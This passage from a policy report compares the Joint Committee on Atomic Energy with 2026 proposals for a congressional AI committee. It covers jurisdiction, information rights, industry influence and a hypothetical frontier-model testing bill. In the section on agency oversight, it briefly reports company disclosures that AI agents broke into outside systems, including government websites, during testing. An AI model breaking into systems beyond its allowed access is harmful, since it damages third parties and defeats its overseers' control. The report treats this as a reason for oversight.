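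The intelligence agencies did not always tell Congress what they were doing. Inouye recalled a chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee who was outraged to discover how much the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, was spending on a new headquarters. Ted Stevens, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, had uncovered a slush fund at the same agency. The duty to keep Congress informed had not always worked for the JCAE either, as in the Fermi dispute.

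However, the Commission mainly complained that the intelligence committees lacked power and that their members could not serve long enough. The Senate committee shared much of its legislation with Armed Services, and the appropriators could fund programs it had rejected. By law, intelligence agencies could spend only money that Congress had specifically authorized, but Graham pointed out that other committees could supply the authorization. JCAE members had no term limit, but senators could serve on the intelligence committee for only eight years, and Graham thought it could take half that time to learn the subject.

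The intelligence committees therefore show that the wording is not enough to make an overseer strong. It may still have mattered to the JCAE, which could use what it learned to write the only atomic bill before Congress. Because the intelligence committees lacked several of the JCAE's powers at once, the comparison cannot establish which of those powers mattered most.

### What joint committees do now

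In 2004, people who knew Congress well still disagreed about whether the JCAE had been effective. Richard Baker, the Senate historian, told Roll Call that it had "the staff, the manpower and the authority" it needed. An unnamed senior Republican Senate aide told the newspaper that it "wasn't really that effective" and that a joint intelligence committee would weaken oversight. The record supports Baker on the committee's resources and influence. The aide's view is easier to defend if effectiveness means finding fault with the agency a committee oversees.

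The aide also said that nobody wants to serve on a joint committee. This was not true of the JCAE, where turnover was low, but it is more plausible for the four permanent joint committees that remain. They deal with the economy, taxation, printing and the Library of Congress, and none can report a bill. Roll Call wrote that they played "virtually no role" in legislation. That understates the role of the Joint Committee on Taxation, whose staff estimates how much revenue tax bills would raise or lose, although the House and Senate tax committees write the bills.

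The Congressional Research Service suggested a compromise that would not require a new permanent committee. The two intelligence committees could stay separate but sit together for budget hearings or to draft the annual authorization bill, as they had for hearings on the 2001 attacks. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to study cyber defense, also preferred separate committees and proposed a select committee on cybersecurity in each chamber. Congress included many of the commission's other recommendations in the next annual defense bill, but not the new committees.

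## The proposals for a congressional AI committee in 2026

Between September and December 2026, five Democratic senators proposed a new congressional committee on AI. Three wanted a Senate committee, and two wanted a joint committee with the House. Slotkin is the only one known to have cited the JCAE as a model. The idea became more realistic in November, when Democrats won both chambers. They take control on January 3, 2027.

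### How Congress divides AI now

No committee in either chamber has AI as its main subject. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a guide for congressional staff in May 2026 that lists eight Senate committees and seven House committees that each handle part of the subject.

The division mostly follows the agencies each committee oversees. Senate Commerce and House Science both cover the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's center for evaluating AI models. The Homeland Security committees cover the civilian cybersecurity agency, and the Intelligence committees cover the National Security Agency, which has its own AI Security Center. The two chambers sometimes divide the work differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of advanced chips, is overseen by the Banking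 Committee in the Senate and the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House.

Several committees have also worked on AI oversight. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee advanced bills to write the government's AI safety institute into law. Homeland Security advanced a bill requiring developers to evaluate their systems for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats. Judiciary promoted a framework for an independent body to license sophisticated AI.

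Congress's work on AI was already spread across committees in 2023. The Brennan Center's *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* (2023) counted at least ten AI hearings in about four months, across eight committees or subcommittees, and called for a committee dedicated to technology. By October 2025, almost every committee was holding hearings and introducing AI legislation, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025).

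Divided jurisdiction is only one reason Congress has passed so little. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. A new committee would not have removed their objections.

### From Gallego's letter to Slotkin's joint committee

Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to the Senate's party leaders in September, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned of a rush to build AI that can improve itself. According to his office's release, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, he asked for a committee with bipartisan leadership and subpoena power. It would make legislative recommendations, a weaker power than reporting bills.

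By late November Gallego seemed to want more. The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026) reported his complaint that several committees split technology issues and his claim that a single select committee could write laws within six months. That is ambitious, but McMahon's special committee came close in 1945 and 1946, taking a little over seven months to get its bill through the Senate. It is also a closer precedent for a Senate select committee than the JCAE is.

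Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar request on September 28, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. He wanted a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026).

After the election, the idea became part of the contest for majority leader between Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate Democrats, and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. In a letter to both dated November 19, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), John Hickenlooper of Colorado suggested that they consider a select committee to "complement the work of our other relevant committees". Hickenlooper also thought the committee would help with "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". Such an appeal is normal in a letter to one's own party leaders, but the JCAE depended on members of both parties who usually agreed.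 Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described Senate Democrats as still debating how best to set guardrails quickly.

Van Hollen responded with a plan, which Giella (2026) reported on November 23 in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. It called for bipartisan AI bills, a bipartisan joint committee and a stronger oversight role for existing committees. Van Hollen also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, an expert office that Congress closed in 1995. The joint committee would help develop legislation and draw on a range of experts, because AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate. The proposed committee sounds closer to an ordinary joint committee than to the JCAE.

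The liberal think tank Center for American Progress also proposed a committee of both chambers, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. The think tank was concerned about automated AI research and development, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

On December 7, Michigan senator Slotkin proposed a bipartisan committee of both chambers on AI safety, modeled on the JCAE, in an interview with Popli (2026), *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*. Slotkin also called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centers and selling powerful chips to China. In a post the same day, Slotkin wrote that the committee should have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry". No committee can pass a law, so this presumably means the power to write bills and report them to the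 floor. The JCAE had that power, but its formal duty was to oversee a government agency rather than an industry.

The table compares the JCAE with four of the plans. It relies on Gallego's September release, Hickenlooper's letter, Giella's account of Van Hollen's plan and Slotkin's post.

| | JCAE | Gallego | Hickenlooper | Van Hollen | Slotkin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chambers | Both | Senate | Senate | Both | Both |
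| Power to report bills | Yes | Recommendations only | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Exclusive jurisdiction | Yes | Not stated | Not stated, but would complement other committees | Not stated, but existing committees would gain power | Not stated |
| Right to information | Yes, by statute | Subpoena power | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Permanence | Permanent, abolished in 1977 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

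Calling a panel a "select committee" settles little. The Senate Intelligence Committee is a select committee, and it has reported bills for 50 years.

The Senate could create a select committee by its own resolution, while a joint committee would need the House to agree. Giving a joint committee the JCAE's right to information would require a law, which President Trump would have to sign or two thirds of each chamber would have to pass over his veto. Even a Senate resolution might need Republican help, because ending debate usually takes 60 votes and Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats.

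### Committee chairs, a commission and a caucus

Schumer preferred to work through the existing committees. A spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had spent months working with incoming Democratic chairs on an AI agenda for January. The chairs would have staff and jurisdiction from the first day, whereas the JCAE was fairly passive for its first three years.

Schumer had tried something similar before. In May 2024, he led a bipartisan group of four senators that published a roadmap for AI legislation. He then met with the committee chairs and urged them to report out bills, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*. Two and a half years later, Congress had still not passed comprehensive rules for AI. But Republicans controlled the Senate for most of that time, so this was a poor test of Schumer's method.

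Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposed a temporary commission that would make its first report within six months. Its members would include congressional committee leaders, former officials, independent experts and AI developers. They would work out what the federal government's role should be and what developers should have to tell it. A new committee would need answers to the same questions before it could write a good bill. But the commission could not send a bill to the floor, and Congress could ignore its recommendations, as it largely ignored the 9/11 Commission's recommendations about congressional committees. Giving developers seats would bring in technical knowledge, but it would also give the industry a direct part in designing its own regulation.

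Two Democrats and a Republican in the House were starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). A caucus is an informal group of members that can build support for a bill but cannot report one or issue a subpoena.

### Which agency would the committee oversee?

No agency does for AI what the AEC did for atomic energy. The nearest equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the evaluation center inside NIST, but Baird points out that NIST builds consensus standards and is not a regulator.

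Other parts of the government also have roles in AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs a White House task force on superintelligence. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* reports that a Democratic and a Republican senator urged Clayton and the White House science office to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety. A joint committee that tried to oversee all these bodies would compete with the committees that already do. It might also struggle to get information from White House advisers, who could claim confidentiality as Strauss did.

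Congress could create an agency along with the committee. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and set up a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Such an agency would give a JCAE-style committee a clear counterpart.

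Even then, the agency could pass on only what it knew. The AEC ran the atomic program itself, so most of what Congress needed was in its own files. But today private companies build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and hold the test results and incident records. Lau and colleagues report that AI companies disclosed in September that their agents had broken into outside systems, including government websites, during testing. Under a duty copied from the 1946 Act, an agency that knew of such a break-in would have had to tell the committee promptly, but the company would not have had to tell the agency.

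Congress could close this gap by requiring companies to report to an agency, and the agency to inform the committee. Gallego's subpoena power would also help, but only once the committee knew what to ask for. A law requiring companies to report may matter more than whether the committee has members from one chamber or both.

AI is also much less secret than atomic energy was. Gallego wrote to the Senate leaders because a researcher had spoken publicly, and journalists and outside experts follow the industry closely. This openness weakens Inouye's objection to concentrating oversight in one committee, since people outside it could still warn of problems. But the committee would also lack the advantage that the JCAE had over less informed members of Congress.

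### Who would give up jurisdiction?

Most members of Congress in the JCAE's time were content to leave atomic energy to the committee, but many members today already have their own plans for AI. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of the investigations that lawmakers say they will pursue in 2027, on subjects that include AI companies, chips, data centers and surveillance. On November 23 Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming House speaker, promised a "wide-ranging investigation" of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department. It seems unlikely that all these members would hand their subjects to a committee of 18 colleagues.

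The subject would also be difficult to define. Atomic energy was easier to define because it depended on a few materials that the government controlled. A bill about AI might concern hiring, copyright, medical devices or weapons. If a joint committee received every bill relating "primarily" to AI, as the JCAE did for atomic energy, sponsors could change a bill's emphasis to steer it toward or away from the committee.

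A committee limited to the dangers of frontier models would be easier to define and would take less jurisdiction from other committees. Slotkin's focus on AI safety suggests this narrower scope. But other committees might then keep control of decisions about chips and data centers, which affect how fast companies can build frontier models.

### What could turn an overseer into a promoter

Slotkin wants to pause advanced AI, so a committee led by like-minded members would be unlikely to promote AI at first. However, party leaders would choose the committee's members, who might serve for decades. The warning that the committee could become a promoter is an inference from the JCAE's history, but some of the pressures that could cause this are already visible.

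Competition with China is probably the strongest argument against a pause. Newsweek reports that opponents argue a pause would help China in the AI race. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would accept a verifiable global pause but considers one unlikely. He wants to slow China through chip controls and tighter lab security so that democracies can move more carefully.

Earlier congressional groups on AI also made American leadership a goal. Schumer's 2024 roadmap recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it, according to *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI* (Jalonick, 2024). WFDD, a public radio station, reported that part of the aim was to "maintain global competitiveness". In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force praised light-touch regulation as a strength that would help keep the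 country "the world's undisputed leader" in AI, according to Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*.

The advocacy group Center for AI Policy, in *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety* (2025), complained that the task force's 273-page report used the word "catastrophic" only once, in a footnote. Counting a word is a crude test, but the complaint is consistent with the other evidence. The JCAE began pressing for expansion soon after the first Soviet atomic test, and an AI committee might react the same way to a Chinese breakthrough.

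Members of Congress face competing pressures over data centers. In 2025, House Energy and Commerce Committee Chair Brett Guthrie wanted to change energy and permitting rules to power AI, according to BGR Group. One critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* also saw "energy accelerationism" at the center of the task force's report. But Hickenlooper's letter mentions families worried about energy bills and farmers worried about water. Members who hear from those constituents have a reason to resist the industry.

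Money is another concern. Amodei's promise to advocate for strong guardrails drew a reply from Thomas Massie, a departing Republican representative from Kentucky. Massie accused technology executives of writing the laws meant to regulate them and of funding politicians through political action committees. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," Newsweek quotes him as saying. His accusation doesn't establish that donations have changed any votes. But companies that ask for regulation could still shape it to suit themselves, and a single powerful committee would give them fewer members to persuade.

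### A hypothetical bill to test frontier models

Suppose a senator and a representative introduce a bill requiring independent tests of frontier models before release. The evaluators would send their results to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, would fine companies that skipped the tests. National security agencies would run classified tests for weapons risks.

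Under the current system, the Senate would normally refer the bill only to the committee with primary jurisdiction, probably Commerce, which oversees both NIST and the Federal Trade Commission. If the sponsors emphasized weapons, the bill might go to Homeland Security instead. In the House, the speaker could name one main committee and send parts of the bill to others. Science covers NIST, Energy and Commerce covers the Federal Trade Commission, and Armed Services or Intelligence might claim the classified tests.

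Each committee could hold hearings and amend its part, and House leaders would have to combine the results. The House and Senate would then need to reconcile their bills. This process would create many chances for companies to weaken the tests and for critics to point out loopholes. If Senate Commerce refused to act, the sponsor could redraft the bill and try Homeland Security.

With a JCAE-style panel, both versions of the bill would go to the same 18 members. They would hear from the companies, evaluators and agencies once, then send the same text to both chambers. This would probably be faster, and the House and Senate would be less likely to need a conference. However, ten members could remove the testing requirement or refuse to report the bill, and no other committee could write a competing bill.

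On either route, opponents could still block the bill on the Senate floor, and the president could veto it.

The panel might make more difference after the bill became law. The Center would hold test results that only the companies and their evaluators had before. If the law also required the Center to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", it would have to report a failed test promptly. Members who learned of the failure before the model's release could question the company and the agency while there was still time to delay the release. The AEC tried to avoid this kind of early questioning in the Fermi dispute.
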